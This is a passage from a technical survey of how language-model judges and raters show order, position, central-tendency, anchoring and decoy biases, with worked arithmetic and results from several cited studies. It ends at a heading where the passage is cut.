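Averaging over orders is the usual way to correct for order effects, but it gives the same result for a model with no preference and a model that ignores the options. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and collected 20 answers in each order. In one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 20 times in both orders, so its average was exactly 50%, which looks like having no preference between the actions. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the actions switched places, and chose the same action 93% of the time.

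Researchers often summarize such choices with an index of how firmly a model takes sides. One such index doubles the distance between 0.5 and the share of responses choosing a given action in each dilemma, then averages the results over all dilemmas. It is 0 if the model splits evenly on every dilemma and 1 if it always chooses the same action within each dilemma. Won and colleagues compared this index with position lock, their term for the proportion of dilemmas in which the model's most common letter was the same in both orders of the options.

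| Model and how the researchers reached it | Firmness index | Position lock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, subscription command-line tool | 0.34 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct connection | 0.66 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct connection with reasoning | 0.64 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, tool with little room to reason | 0.06 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, direct connection with reasoning | 0.63 | 22% |

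In the restricted setup, DeepSeek gave the same letter whatever the dilemma, which made it look almost perfectly neutral on the index. With reasoning enabled, it took sides about as firmly as Opus. Won and colleagues treat the reasoning results as evidence that the low scores were measuring something other than the models' true values, but not as a measure of those values.

Chance alone would produce some position lock. A model that chose each answer at random from two letters would have the same most common letter in both orders about 34% of the time. The figure is below 50% because a 10–10 split doesn't count as a lock. DeepSeek's 100% and Opus's 61% are clearly above this level, but Opus's 39% is not.

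Won and colleagues recommend reporting position lock next to any averaged result, and not interpreting an even split until position lock has been ruled out. If a model is locked on some questions, researchers should also report its choices on the others separately. They should name the software and the reasoning setting, since either can change the result.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* uses a finer breakdown for judge models that can declare a tie. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs, each in both orders. It names the same winner both times for 50 pairs, ties both times for 10, reverses its winner for 25, and ties in only one order for 15. Its overall consistency is 60%, but it picks the same winner in both orders for only half the pairs. Reporting both figures prevents a judge from looking reliable merely because it often declares ties.

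For judges that also say how much better an answer is, *The Format is the Filter* (2026) separates preference from position with a little arithmetic. A verdict runs from +2, when the answer in slot A is much better, to −2, when the answer in slot B is. The judge sees the candidate answer first in slot A and then in slot B:

preference for the candidate = (first verdict − second verdict) / 2

bias toward slot A = (first verdict + second verdict) / 2

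Verdicts of +2 and 0 give a preference of 1 and a slot bias of 1. Verdicts of +1 and +1 give a preference of 0 and a slot bias of 1. The method assumes the scale's steps are equal, and it can give wrong results near the ends, where a verdict can't move any further.

### How averaging can shrink a real compromise effect

Averaging can also make a real compromise effect look smaller than it is. For example, the logit model could have three equally attractive plans, with a compromise bonus of 0.5 for the middle-priced one and a separate bonus for whichever plan is on the second line.

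| Bonus for the second line | Sorted list, no compromise effect | Sorted list, compromise effect | Average over six orders, compromise effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 79% | 86% | 40% |
| 4 | 96% | 98% | 35% |

The figures are the middle plan's share of choices. In the sorted lists, most of its apparent popularity comes from being on the second line. Averaging removes the influence of position, so without a compromise effect every figure in the last column would be 33%. But the compromise effect also shrinks, from about 12 points to 6 and then to 1, because the plan on the second line is chosen nearly every time and the compromise bonus rarely changes the outcome. At temperature zero, the effect in this example would disappear whenever the second-line bonus was larger than 0.5.

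Researchers who can read a model's probabilities can avoid this by averaging the logarithm of the odds instead of the shares. In the example, the middle plan's log odds against either neighbor average 0.5 over the six orders, however large the bonus for the second line. Buchanan and Foster corrected for position in this way. For models that return only answers, the next best method is Yin and colleagues' approach of sampling many times at a higher temperature. This takes many samples if the model picks the same line almost every time.

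### A design that separates the explanations

A single menu can't show whether a model likes the $10 plan because it is the middle one or because it is a good plan. The solution is to put the same plan in the middle of one price range and at the end of another. For instance, a researcher could use three menus:

- $10 and $20
- $5, $10 and $20
- $10, $20 and $40

The $10 plan is in the middle of the second menu and at the cheap end of the third. The $20 plan is at the expensive end of the second menu and in the middle of the third. The question is how the odds between these two plans change from the first menu. The explanations make different predictions, once the researcher has balanced order and labels:

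| Explanation | When the $5 plan is added | When the $40 plan is added |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise effect | Shift toward $10 | Shift toward $20 |
| Avoidance of the lowest quality | Shift toward $10 | No shift |
| Similar plans take each other's buyers | Shift toward $20 | Shift toward $10 |
| Fixed preference between the plans | No shift | No shift |
| Position or label bias alone | No shift | No shift |

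The position lock distinguishes the last two rows, and it is easier to detect with three options than with two. A model that chose at random once in each of the six orders would pick the same line every time in only 1 case out of 243.

To separate letters from places, the researcher should show each three-plan menu in all six orders and with all six arrangements of the letters A, B and C. That makes 36 versions of each menu, plus four for the pair. The analysis can then give every plan a score with four parts:

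score = value of the plan + effect of its line + effect of its letter + m, if its price is between the other two

A positive m is the compromise effect. Researchers can estimate m separately from the plan's value only because the $10 and $20 plans each appear both in the middle and at an end. Valkanova and Yordanov's recruiter study already had much of this structure, since it covered all six orders and moved the third candidate to either side.

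Scrambling the letters may confuse a model, because a list that runs B, C, A is unusual. When Zheng, Zhou and colleagues scrambled the letters on MMLU, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 63.9%. A useful check would be to remove the letters and have the model answer with the plan's name.

The design could also show whether sorting by price affects the model's choice. In a list of three, the middle-priced plan is on the second line only when the list is in price order, rising or falling. If being on the second line increases how often the model picks that plan more than it does for the other plans, sorting may make the compromise easier for the model to recognize. Averaging over the six orders would then understate how often the model picks the middle option on ordinary shop pages, many of which sort by price.

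## Whether models avoid the ends of a scale

A model that rates one answer at a time isn't choosing from a list, so the order of options can't push it toward the middle. It could still favor the middle of the scale and avoid the ends. This central tendency bias is well known in human raters, and several recent studies report it in models. These studies usually measure compression, in which strong work gets lower scores than people gave it and weak work gets higher ones. A reluctance to use the ends would cause compression, but so would random mistakes or sensible caution, and the average scores can look the same in all three cases.

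### Scoring clock drawings

In the Clock Drawing Test, which screens for cognitive impairment, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven. Clinicians score the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) gave 597 of these drawings, with a short description of each score, to GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The drawings, which already had human scores, came from a US study of people aged 65 and over. The researchers used 100 drawings for each score except 0, for which they had only 97.

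GPT-5 came within one point of the human score 92% of the time, about as often as an image model trained on thousands of drawings from the same study (91%). But it did badly at both ends of the scale, scoring 57 of the 97 true 0s as 1 and 60 of the 100 true 5s as 4. Gemini gave a 5 to only 3 of the 100 true 5s. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern on a separate set of drawings from Thai patients.

The researchers tried two changes to GPT-5's prompt. In one, they added 30 scored drawings, five for each score, in case the model couldn't recognize a 0 or a 5. In the other, they removed the medical terms, in case these made the model avoid anything like a firm diagnosis.

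| Prompt for GPT-5 | True 0s scored 0 | True 5s scored 5 | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35% | 22% | 0.67 |
| With 30 scored examples | 41% | 52% | 0.56 |
| Without medical terms | 37% | 5% | 0.82 |

The examples helped a lot at the top and a little at the bottom, and removing the medical terms made results worse. Because neither change eliminated the compression, Zhang and colleagues consider it an intrinsic tendency of current models. They suggest that training on human feedback may have passed on human raters' dislike of extreme scores, but they did not test this. The gain from 22% to 52% suggests that much of the trouble at the top arose because GPT-5 lacked information about where these graders drew the line between a 4 and a 5.

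GPT-5's surplus scores were mostly 1s and 4s, so it avoided the ends of the scale without favoring 2 or 3. It also compressed the scale only slightly more than the trained model did. For each extra point in the human score, GPT-5's average score rose by 0.049 points less than the trained model's, or about a quarter of a point less over the whole scale.

The errors at the ends may matter less for patients than the paper suggests. Its screening rule treats a score of 3 or below as a sign of impairment, so scoring a 5 as a 4 or a 0 as a 1 doesn't change anyone's result. General strictness is a bigger problem, because Gemini gave a 3 or lower to 72% of the drawings that people had scored 4 or 5. Its shortage of 5s was therefore partly due to harsh marking across the upper half of the scale.

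### How random errors can look like avoidance

A judge's average scores can shift toward the middle of a scale even if it has no preference for middle scores, because an error on an item at either end can only move the score away from that end. Suppose a judge gives the right score 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random from 1 to 5. The random picks average 3, so items that deserve a 5 average 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.4, and items that deserve a 1 average 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6.

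Now suppose a second judge identifies every essay's true score but avoids the ends of the scale, giving a 4 to 60% of the true 5s and a 2 to 60% of the true 1s. Its averages for those two groups are also 4.4 and 1.6, but its scores are distributed very differently from the first judge's. The table assumes equal numbers of essays at each true score.

| | Judge with random errors | Judge that avoids the ends |
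|---|---|---|
| Average score for true 5s | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| True 5s scored 5 | 76% | 40% |
| True 5s scored 4 | 6% | 60% |
| True 5s scored 1 | 6% | 0% |
| 5s as a share of all scores | 20% | 8% |
| Average true score of essays scored 5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |

The judge with random errors uses 5 as often as it should but gives some 5s to the wrong essays. The judge that avoids the ends of the scale gives too few 5s, but only to essays that deserve them. Researchers can tell the two apart by checking how often a judge uses each score and the quality of the work it gives end scores.

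By this check, GPT-5's clock scores look different at the two ends. It gave a 0 to 34 of the true 0s and only 2 of the true 1s, so its 0s were rare and nearly always right. That fits avoidance, although a strict reading of "not recognizable as a clock" would produce the same result. At the top, it gave a 5 to 22 of the true 5s and 26 of the true 4s. These rates are about the same, so GPT-5 wasn't telling the two groups apart, at least not in the way the human graders did. This weakens Zhang and colleagues' argument that the figures rule out a perception problem, which they base on GPT-5 being able to give 5s but giving few to the drawings that deserved them. GPT-5 may also have been reluctant to give 5s, since it gave them to only about a quarter of the 200 drawings in these two groups.

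Compression can also come from reasonable caution. The test sample had similar numbers of drawings at every score, but 0s are very rare in practice. The researchers found only 97 in a test set of roughly 12,700 drawings, all of which are in the sample. If a flaw is three times as common among 0s as among 1s, but there are five 1s for every 0, a drawing with that flaw is more likely to be a 1, by odds of 5 to 3. A rater who reasons this way will make fewer mistakes in a clinic but will seem biased against 0s in a balanced sample.

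### Essay scores

In a larger study of essay grading, *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 essays by US students in grades 6 to 10 on a scale from 1 to 6. The paper includes the full distributions, in which 97% of the models' scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. The models gave an average score of 4.00 to essays that people scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that people scored 1.

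Only 3% of the models' scores were 1, 5 or 6, which is too few for random errors alone to explain. If the models had matched the human score 70% of the time and otherwise picked at random from 1 to 6, the figure would have been about 26%. They seem to have stayed close to the score of a typical essay rather than the middle of the scale. Their usual range of 2 to 4 is centered on 3, which is closer to the average human score for these essays, 2.94, than to the scale's midpoint of 3.5.

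The human graders also gave more credit for length than the models did. The average human score rose from 1.88 for the shortest fifth of the essays to 4.07 for the longest fifth, while the models' scores rose much less. A model that gives little credit for length will give lower scores to the long essays that people rated 5 or 6, even if it has no tendency to avoid top marks. Rangel and Davalos point out that such a model may be following the official criteria more closely than the graders were.

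They then tried to correct the scores, using 100 essays with known human scores. One method averaged the scores from the three best models and moved the boundaries between scores, so that an average of 3.7 might count as a 5. Another method also used essay length. One version of this second method gave a 4 to a 610-word essay that all three models had scored 3. The human score was 5.

| Method | Human 5s and 6s that got a 5 or 6 | Human 1s that got a 1 | Off by two points or more |
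|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, no correction | 9% | 21% | 6.6% |
| Three best models, new boundaries | 49% | 52% | 10.2% |
| Three best models, new boundaries and length | 71% | 45% | 3.2% |

The models underused the ends of the scale, but a good part of the compression came from disagreement with the human graders over which essays belonged there. New boundaries recovered about half of the extreme essays, so the models' scores held some of the needed information. The boundaries would have fixed the problem if the models had ranked the essays as people did and merely avoided the end scores. But large errors also became more common, which means the models had often failed to pick out the same essays as the graders. Adding length corrected many of these errors.

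Rangel and Davalos also tested four Claude models on 50 of the essays. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, agreed with the human scores about as well as human graders agree with one another. A sample of 50 would contain only about four essays scored 5 or 6, too few to show much about how these newer models use the top of the scale.

### Judges with a favorite score

Some judging models favor a score other than the middle one. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five models score other models' answers from 1 to 5. GPT-4o favored 4, Mistral Small gave 4s more often than human graders did, and DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the answers a 5. Zhang and colleagues cite this study as evidence that judges avoid extreme scores, but DeepSeek-V3 favored the top score, and a preference for 4 is better described as lenient scoring or a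 bias toward that number.

Li and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether small changes to the prompt would change the scores. They reordered the descriptions of the five scores, replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals, or added a reference answer with a score attached. The table shows how many scores changed for the largest set of answers with human grades.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
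|---|---|---|
| Scores described from 5 down to 1 | 24% | 46% |
| Scores described in random order | 23% | 35% |
| Letter grades | 18% | 31% |
| Roman numerals | 17% | 33% |
| Reference answer with a score of 5 | 46% | 36% |

Most of these changes were small. The first four moved GPT-4o's scores by an average of 0.19 to 0.29 points, and most models' score distributions kept their general shape. Describing the scores from 5 down to 1 slightly raised the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human scores, from 0.57 to 0.58. Adding a reference answer with a score of 5 changed the most scores for GPT-4o but gave some of the most accurate results, so many of the changes were probably corrections. Reference answers with scores from 1 to 4 pulled several judges' ratings toward those scores, a form of anchoring.

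These percentages probably overstate the effect of the prompt, because a model can change its score even when the prompt stays the same. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this by running the same prompt twice. Across seven judges and five sets of answers, the two runs gave identical scores 64% to 98% of the time, even at temperature zero.

They then reversed the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant the worst, and subtracted each score from 6 to convert it back. When scoring summaries, GPT-4o mini matched its own earlier scores 90% of the time with the scale unchanged but 65% with it reversed. For GPT-5.4, the match rate fell from 86% to 82%. The drop exceeded the researchers' threshold of 2 percentage points in 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and answer set, so the numbers themselves usually had some influence on the scores.

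Reversing a five-point scale can show whether a judge gives many 4s because it favors the number or because it is generous. A judge that favors the number will still write 4 on the reversed scale, where it means poor work and converts back to 2, while a generous judge will write 2, which converts back to 4. But the test can miss central tendency bias entirely. Reversing the scale leaves 3 unchanged and swaps 1 with 5, so a judge that avoids both ends equally could give matching scores after conversion.

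### Random numbers

Models clearly avoid the ends of a range when asked for a random number. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), Ansari asked 18 families of open-weight models for a random whole number between 1 and a maximum that ranged from 5 to 100. Base models returned the lowest and highest numbers 30% to 60% as often as they returned each number in between, on average. Instruction-tuned models almost never returned the lowest or highest number.

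Earlier studies had models answer many times and counted the results, which can miss rare answers. A number with a probability of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 100 answers. Ansari instead calculated the probability of each number from the model's own token probabilities:

P(number) = sum over its spellings of [P(the tokens that spell it) × P(stopping there)]

Each number has two spellings, with and without a space in front, which models often treat as different tokens. The calculation includes the probability that the model stops after the number, because a model that writes "1" may be starting to write "17". If it writes "1" with a probability of 0.30 and then stops 20% of the time, that spelling adds 0.06 to the probability of the answer 1. Ansari then rescaled the probabilities so that they added up to 1 across all the numbers in the range.

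Models usually favored the middle number in the range from 1 to 5, but not in longer ranges. From 1 to 5, the most likely answer was 3 in 30 of the 33 combinations of tuned model and prompt format, and in 13 of the 16 base models. From 1 to 10, the most likely answer was 7 in 28 of the 33 tuned cases. From 1 to 100, the most common favorite was 42, in 13 cases. Choosing 3 from the five-point range is weak evidence of a preference for the middle, because a model that avoids both ends can only choose 2, 3 or 4.

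A request for a random number also gives the model no reason to prefer one number to another, whereas a rating depends on the quality of the work. People may avoid 0 and 9 when asked for a random digit because those digits don't seem random, and a model could have learned the same habit without being reluctant to give a terrible essay a 1. Ansari did not test ratings, used one main prompt and included no model with more than 8 billion parameters.

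There is some evidence of a link. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, asked five open-weight models for random numbers and used the results to correct their ratings, in much the same way as PriDe corrects for a preferred letter. If a model overproduces 4s as random numbers, the method lowers the probability of a 4 when it rates a text:

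corrected score for a number = original score + λ × log(uniform probability / probability as a random number)

The scores are the model's internal ones, before it turns them into probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The method generally improved ratings on three of the four tasks. When the models rated summaries, their average correlation with human ratings was 0.34 without the correction, 0.35 with it, and 0.38 when the researchers also put the rating instructions before the request for a random number. The preferences that affect ratings therefore seem to depend on the task, and a plain request for a random number measures them poorly.

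The size of the effect in Ansari's study supports the same conclusion. For the range from 1 to 5, the typical tuned model returned a 1 about one ten-thousandth as often as it returned 2, 3 and 4 on average. If the same bias applied in full to ratings, correcting for it would multiply the odds of a 1 by about 10,000. Asato and colleagues chose λ separately using sample ratings, and some values were as low as 0.1. With λ at 0.1, the same correction would multiply those odds by only 2.5.

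### Opinion surveys

Opinion questions have no correct answer, so researchers compare models' answers with those of human respondents. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten models, 20 times each. They compared the models' most common answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries, and found that two models, Mistral Large and a version of Claude Opus, tended to choose middle answers. The Claude model is listed as Opus 4.7 in the main text but as Opus 4.6 in the appendix.

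The evidence that models avoid the ends of a scale is indirect. Wightman and colleagues measured how close each model's answers were to each person's. A model that always picks the middle will be closest to people with moderate answers, so they looked for models whose match got worse as people's answers became more extreme. They note that a model answering at random would show the same pattern. Random answering is unlikely here, because each of the three models gave the same answer in all 20 runs on about two-thirds to three-quarters of the questions. Still, they don't report how often any model chose the exact midpoint, and 21 of the questions used a six-point scale, which has no midpoint.

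Models can also give a narrower range of answers when they simulate particular people. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave models 11 facts about each of 100 Lithuanian employees, such as age, education and position, and had the models answer 68 questions about work as each employee would. The researchers cite earlier work in which simulated samples matched people's average answers but varied less than real ones.

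This may be another case of reasonable caution, because the 11 facts are weak predictors of how someone will answer. A statistical model that used them predicted individual answers only 1.0% better than the answer frequencies of other employees did. With so little information, a model has no good way to identify who will give an extreme answer. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) found something similar with a question about how much risk people would take with their savings. Its simulated respondents bunched in the middle more when the model had only demographic facts than when it also had people's earlier survey answers.

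Researchers can add to the compression by averaging a forecast into a single answer. Some of the models that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested return a probability for every point on the scale. Suppose a model gives an employee a 40% chance of answering 5, a 30% chance of 4, a 20% chance of 3 and a 10% chance of 2, for an average of 4. If 100 employees all have this forecast, the expected number of 5s is 40, but recording the average for each employee produces a hundred 4s. In their tests, the full probabilities, averaged over all respondents, came much closer to the real distribution of answers than the rounded averages did.

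A neutral answer is also different from a midpoint, because "depends" may be the best answer to a question that leaves out important details, while a 3 out of 5 takes a definite, moderate position. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" instead of choosing a side, and the neutral share of their stated preferences ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models.

The European survey covered subjects such as trust, climate change and gender equality, but not AI, so we can't infer from it whether models would give middling answers about AI risk. The essay results suggest that a middling answer could be either the middle of the scale or the typical answer. Asked for the probability of human extinction, a model drawn to the middle of the scale would answer about 50%, while one drawn to the typical answer would repeat the figure experts most often give.

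## How earlier scores and extra candidates change a verdict

The prompt given to a judging model often contains more than the answer to be judged. If a system sends weak answers back for revision, the next prompt may include the first attempt's score. Other systems put several competing answers in one prompt. Either addition can change the verdict on the same answer. Only extra candidates could cause a compromise effect, but an earlier score can also move ratings toward the middle of a scale.

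### An earlier score in the prompt

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. GPT-5.2 had written the texts to be "competent but not exceptional". Each text appeared in three kinds of prompt:

- with no information about earlier attempts
- with a note that the text was a revision
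- with the revision note, an attempt number and an earlier score

The researchers drew the earlier score at random from 0 to 3.99, so it carried no information about the text. They made 192,000 calls across four temperatures.

Comparing the third prompt with the first gives the total effect of the added information, and comparing the second with the first gives the effect of calling the text a revision. The third prompt differs from the second in its layout and in including both the score and the attempt number, so Kapetanovic and colleagues don't attribute the difference in results to the score alone. To isolate the score's effect, they would need a matching prompt with an irrelevant number in place of the score.

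The table shows the total effect.

| Model | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The drop in score was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. Across models, scores fell by an average of about 0.3 points for summaries, factual answers and creative writing, but by only 0.05 for code reviews. With 20 texts, the estimates for single models can be rough. For example, Claude's drop could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.14 points.

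These drops don't prove anchoring. Every earlier score was below the pass mark, so a model may have given a lower score simply because the text had already failed once. If the number itself pulls the new score toward it, an earlier score of 1 should lower the new score more than a 3.9 does. Follow-up tests of GPT-4.1 gave mixed results. On one piece of creative writing, its score almost always began with a 4, whatever the earlier score. On one summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27. A straight line fitted to the summary results gives a drop of roughly 0.8 points after an earlier score of 1 and only 0.05 after a 3.9. The experiment can't show whether a high earlier score would raise a rating, because it didn't include any.

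A lower score may also be reasonable, because the prompt presented the earlier score as genuine, and a teacher who hears that a colleague failed an essay might well look harder for faults. But the second score is then no longer independent, which matters to anyone who averages the two scores or treats their agreement as confirmation.

Anchoring can also be mistaken for central tendency bias. In the creative writing test, the probability of a score beginning with 5 fell from 93% to almost zero when the prompt included an earlier score. Someone looking only at the scores might conclude that GPT-4.1 avoids the top of the scale.

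Prompt instructions did not reliably help. On the summary, GPT-4.1's score dropped by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.63 when it had to analyze the text step by step, and 0.46 when a warning told it to disregard earlier scores, although the warning did stop the size of the earlier score from mattering. The warning worked better in a test with 219 marketing messages that an older classifier had labeled correctly. Showing GPT-4.1 a wrong earlier label cut its accuracy from 76% to 68%, but with the warning its accuracy was 74% whether or not it saw the wrong label. Leaving earlier verdicts out of the prompt is safer where the system allows it.

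### Swapping the third answer

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge's preference between two answers depends on a third. Two Llama 3 models judged answers A, B and C to the same question, then A, B and D, with A and B in the same order both times. The researchers counted how often the preference between A and B reversed. A judge that obeyed independence of irrelevant alternatives and never varied at random would have no reversals.

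| Model | Third answer shown last | Third answer shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

The paper gives no reversal rate for repeated runs of an identical prompt, so random variation could explain some of these cases. Many reversals may also involve answers of nearly equal quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that produce most inconsistencies are often the least important for getting a ranking right.

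The difference between the two columns is more informative, because random variation should affect both about equally. The third answer may have had more influence when it came first because a Llama model processes text from left to right. An answer shown first can change how the model represents both A and B, while one shown last can affect only the final comparison.

Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, tested whether a misleading article looks more credible next to an obviously false one, the decoy. Nine models and 540 people rated the credibility of articles about COVID-19 treatments. Some saw the misleading article next to the decoy, while others saw it next to an unrelated article.

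This comparison excludes two Claude 3 models because their published averages duplicate those of a Llama model. For the other seven models, across three medical topics, the decoy significantly raised the misleading article's rating in 12 of 21 cases and lowered it in 3. In those tests, the prompt included the model's own ratings from earlier in the session. When each set of articles had its own prompt, the rating rose in 5 cases and fell in 6, so there was no consistent effect. Earlier ratings may therefore have contributed to the apparent decoy effect. People's ratings showed no significant effect overall, though many participants never opened the decoy.

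### Comparing two answers or scoring one

Pointwise judging avoids the problem of the third answer because the judge sees only one answer at a time. Tripathi and colleagues found that it was also less influenced by style. They took the answer that a judge had ranked lower and rewrote it to sound more confident, wordy or flattering without changing its content. The rewritten answer overtook its rival about 35% of the time in pairwise judging, but only about 9% of the time when the judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

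Another test used pairs of answers that followed every formatting instruction equally well, so a tie was the correct verdict. The four judges gave equal scores in 85–93% of cases when they scored the answers separately, but declared a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons. When one answer broke one or two of three instructions but sounded confident, accuracy fell sharply in direct comparisons and held steady in separate scoring.

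Tripathi and colleagues recommend pointwise scores for tasks such as checking whether an answer is correct or follows instructions. The evidence supports this for the four open-weight models they tested, all now fairly old. But equal scores are an advantage only when the answers are equally good. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that judges scoring single answers tend to be generous. On a scale from 1 to 10, two of its judges gave average scores between 7 and 8 even to answers that had lost a comparison. A judge that gives nearly everything a 7 is hard to mislead with a confident tone, but it is little help in choosing between two good answers. Showing it both answers can reveal the difference.

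*TrustJudge* (2025) measures how often scores and direct comparisons disagree. It counts a conflict when the higher-scoring answer doesn't win the comparison, or when two answers get equal scores but one wins. In Tripathi and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5 72B gave equal scores to 88% of the evenly matched pairs but called only 7.3% of them ties in direct comparison, so at least 81% of the pairs count as conflicts. The equal scores were right here because the pairs were evenly matched, but a conflict alone doesn't show which method is wrong.

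### The Jev test

Jev, the earlier example of similar options taking share from each other, is a typed decision model. Models in this new class give each listed option a probability in a single step, and most are language models with further training for this purpose.

Rajput and colleagues registered their hypotheses and decision rules before running their test of Jev. Their main problem was that Jev gives slightly different probabilities when asked the same thing twice, so any added option will seem to have some effect. They ran every list of options twice and used the difference between the two runs to estimate the random variation. For each question, they calculated

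y = (change in log odds)² − (d₃² + d₂²) / 2

The change in log odds measures how much adding a third option shifted the balance between the right answer and its strongest rival. The other two terms, d₃ and d₂, are the differences between repeated runs with three options and with two. Each difference contains the noise of two runs, so half its square estimates the noise variance of one. If the log odds moved by 0.40 and the repeats differed by 0.20 and 0.10, then y = 0.16 − 0.025 = 0.135. The value of y could be off for any one question, but random variation cancels out in the average over many questions. The square root of that average is the typical size of the real shift.

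On the two main sets of questions, the typical shift was 0.20 to 0.52, depending on the kind of option added, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 for noise. Even an unrelated news topic, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, caused a shift of at least 0.20. As in the Llama test, similar options had a larger effect when they came first in the list. A shift of 0.3 would turn a probability of 70% into about 63% or 76%, which rarely changes the winner. On questions from bank customers, adding an option other than a paraphrase changed Jev's top choice 5–6% of the time, compared with 1% for repeating the call.

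The effect grew with the length of the list. When the list was padded with unrelated options, the typical shift rose from 0.26 with four options to 1.02 with 255. A shift of 1.02 is enough to turn 70% into about 46% or 86%. A cutoff such as "act if the probability is above 70%" therefore means something different for a short list than for a long one.

The separate yes/no questions described earlier kept the typical shift below 0.02, and they could share one call without affecting one another. But they lost more accuracy relative to choosing from the full list as the number of options grew. With 128 options, picking the one with the highest "yes" probability was right 69% of the time, compared with 85% when Jev chose from the list. The full list is therefore better for finding the right answer, though the yes/no questions are better for getting scores that stay comparable across lists.

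Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Choices, Fewer Decisions*, studied the effect of added options that are points on a rating scale. They tested Jev and eight similar models on 36 sets of texts with graded labels, such as levels of toxicity. They measured how much of a scale each model used by calculating an "effective number" of labels, which is 5 if five labels are used equally and 1 if only one is used. The models' effective number was 60–76% of the figure for the correct labels, and the gap widened when the same texts were rated on finer scales.

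Jev's most common rating was in the lower part of the scale for 21 sets, the middle for 9 and the upper part for 6, so its ratings were not generally concentrated in the middle. On a balanced toxicity scale with 14 levels, it gave the lowest level 66% of the time. Adding points to a scale can therefore make a model's ratings bunch together without drawing them toward the midpoint.

### Duplicate answers

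Option splitting, or dividing one option into several versions of itself, distorts a verdict even when a system obeys independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% and a wrong one 40%. If someone adds five exact copies of the wrong answer, each with the same score as the original, the odds between the right answer and each version of the wrong one stay at 60 to 40. But the right answer's share falls to 60 / (60 + 6 × 40), or 20%, while the six versions of the wrong answer share the other 80%.

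Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026), in *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, measured the effect by adding five paraphrases of one wrong answer to questions about what a customer wanted. A small Qwen model's accuracy fell from 96% to 57%. The model scores each option separately, so the extra errors must have come from paraphrases that scored higher than the original wording. Exact copies would have scored the same as the original, and the right answer would still have beaten them. Rajput and colleagues found that Jev similarly preferred the paraphrase of a wrong answer to the original in 25% of cases.

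Ahmmed and Tuhin's correction estimates how crowded each option's neighborhood is and reduces its weight accordingly:

corrected weight = original weight / c

Here c is 1 plus the sum of the option's similarities to the others, ignoring similarities below a threshold. With six identical copies, c is 6 for each copy and 1 for the right answer. The copies then have a combined weight of 40, and the right answer is back at 60%. The correction is provably exact for identical copies, but real paraphrases are only similar.

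| Model and questions | Original list | With five paraphrases | With paraphrases and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, customer requests | 96% | 57% | 74% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, banking | 75% | 43% | 51% |
| Laya 421M, customer requests | 88% | 56% | 56% |
| Jeva 4B, mixed decisions | 32% | 13% | 13% |

The correction helped Qwen because paraphrases don't change its scores for the other options. Laya and Jeva process the options together, so the paraphrases distorted their scores before the correction was applied. For Laya, the researchers added a small trained component and stopped the options from influencing one another. This raised accuracy on lists with paraphrases to 74% but lowered accuracy on ordinary lists to 78%. They avoided that loss by using the new version only for lists with near-duplicates. Each figure comes from just 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

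Using this correction in a study of the compromise effect would be a mistake, because it would penalize the middle option for resembling both of its neighbors. Suppose three options are equally attractive, the middle one has a similarity of 0.6 to each of the others, and the similarity between the two extremes is below the threshold. With the method's default settings, which square each similarity, c is 1.72 for the middle option and 1.36 for each extreme. The correction would cut the middle option's share from 33% to 28%, even though the set contains no added duplicates.

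### No test of the compromise effect yet

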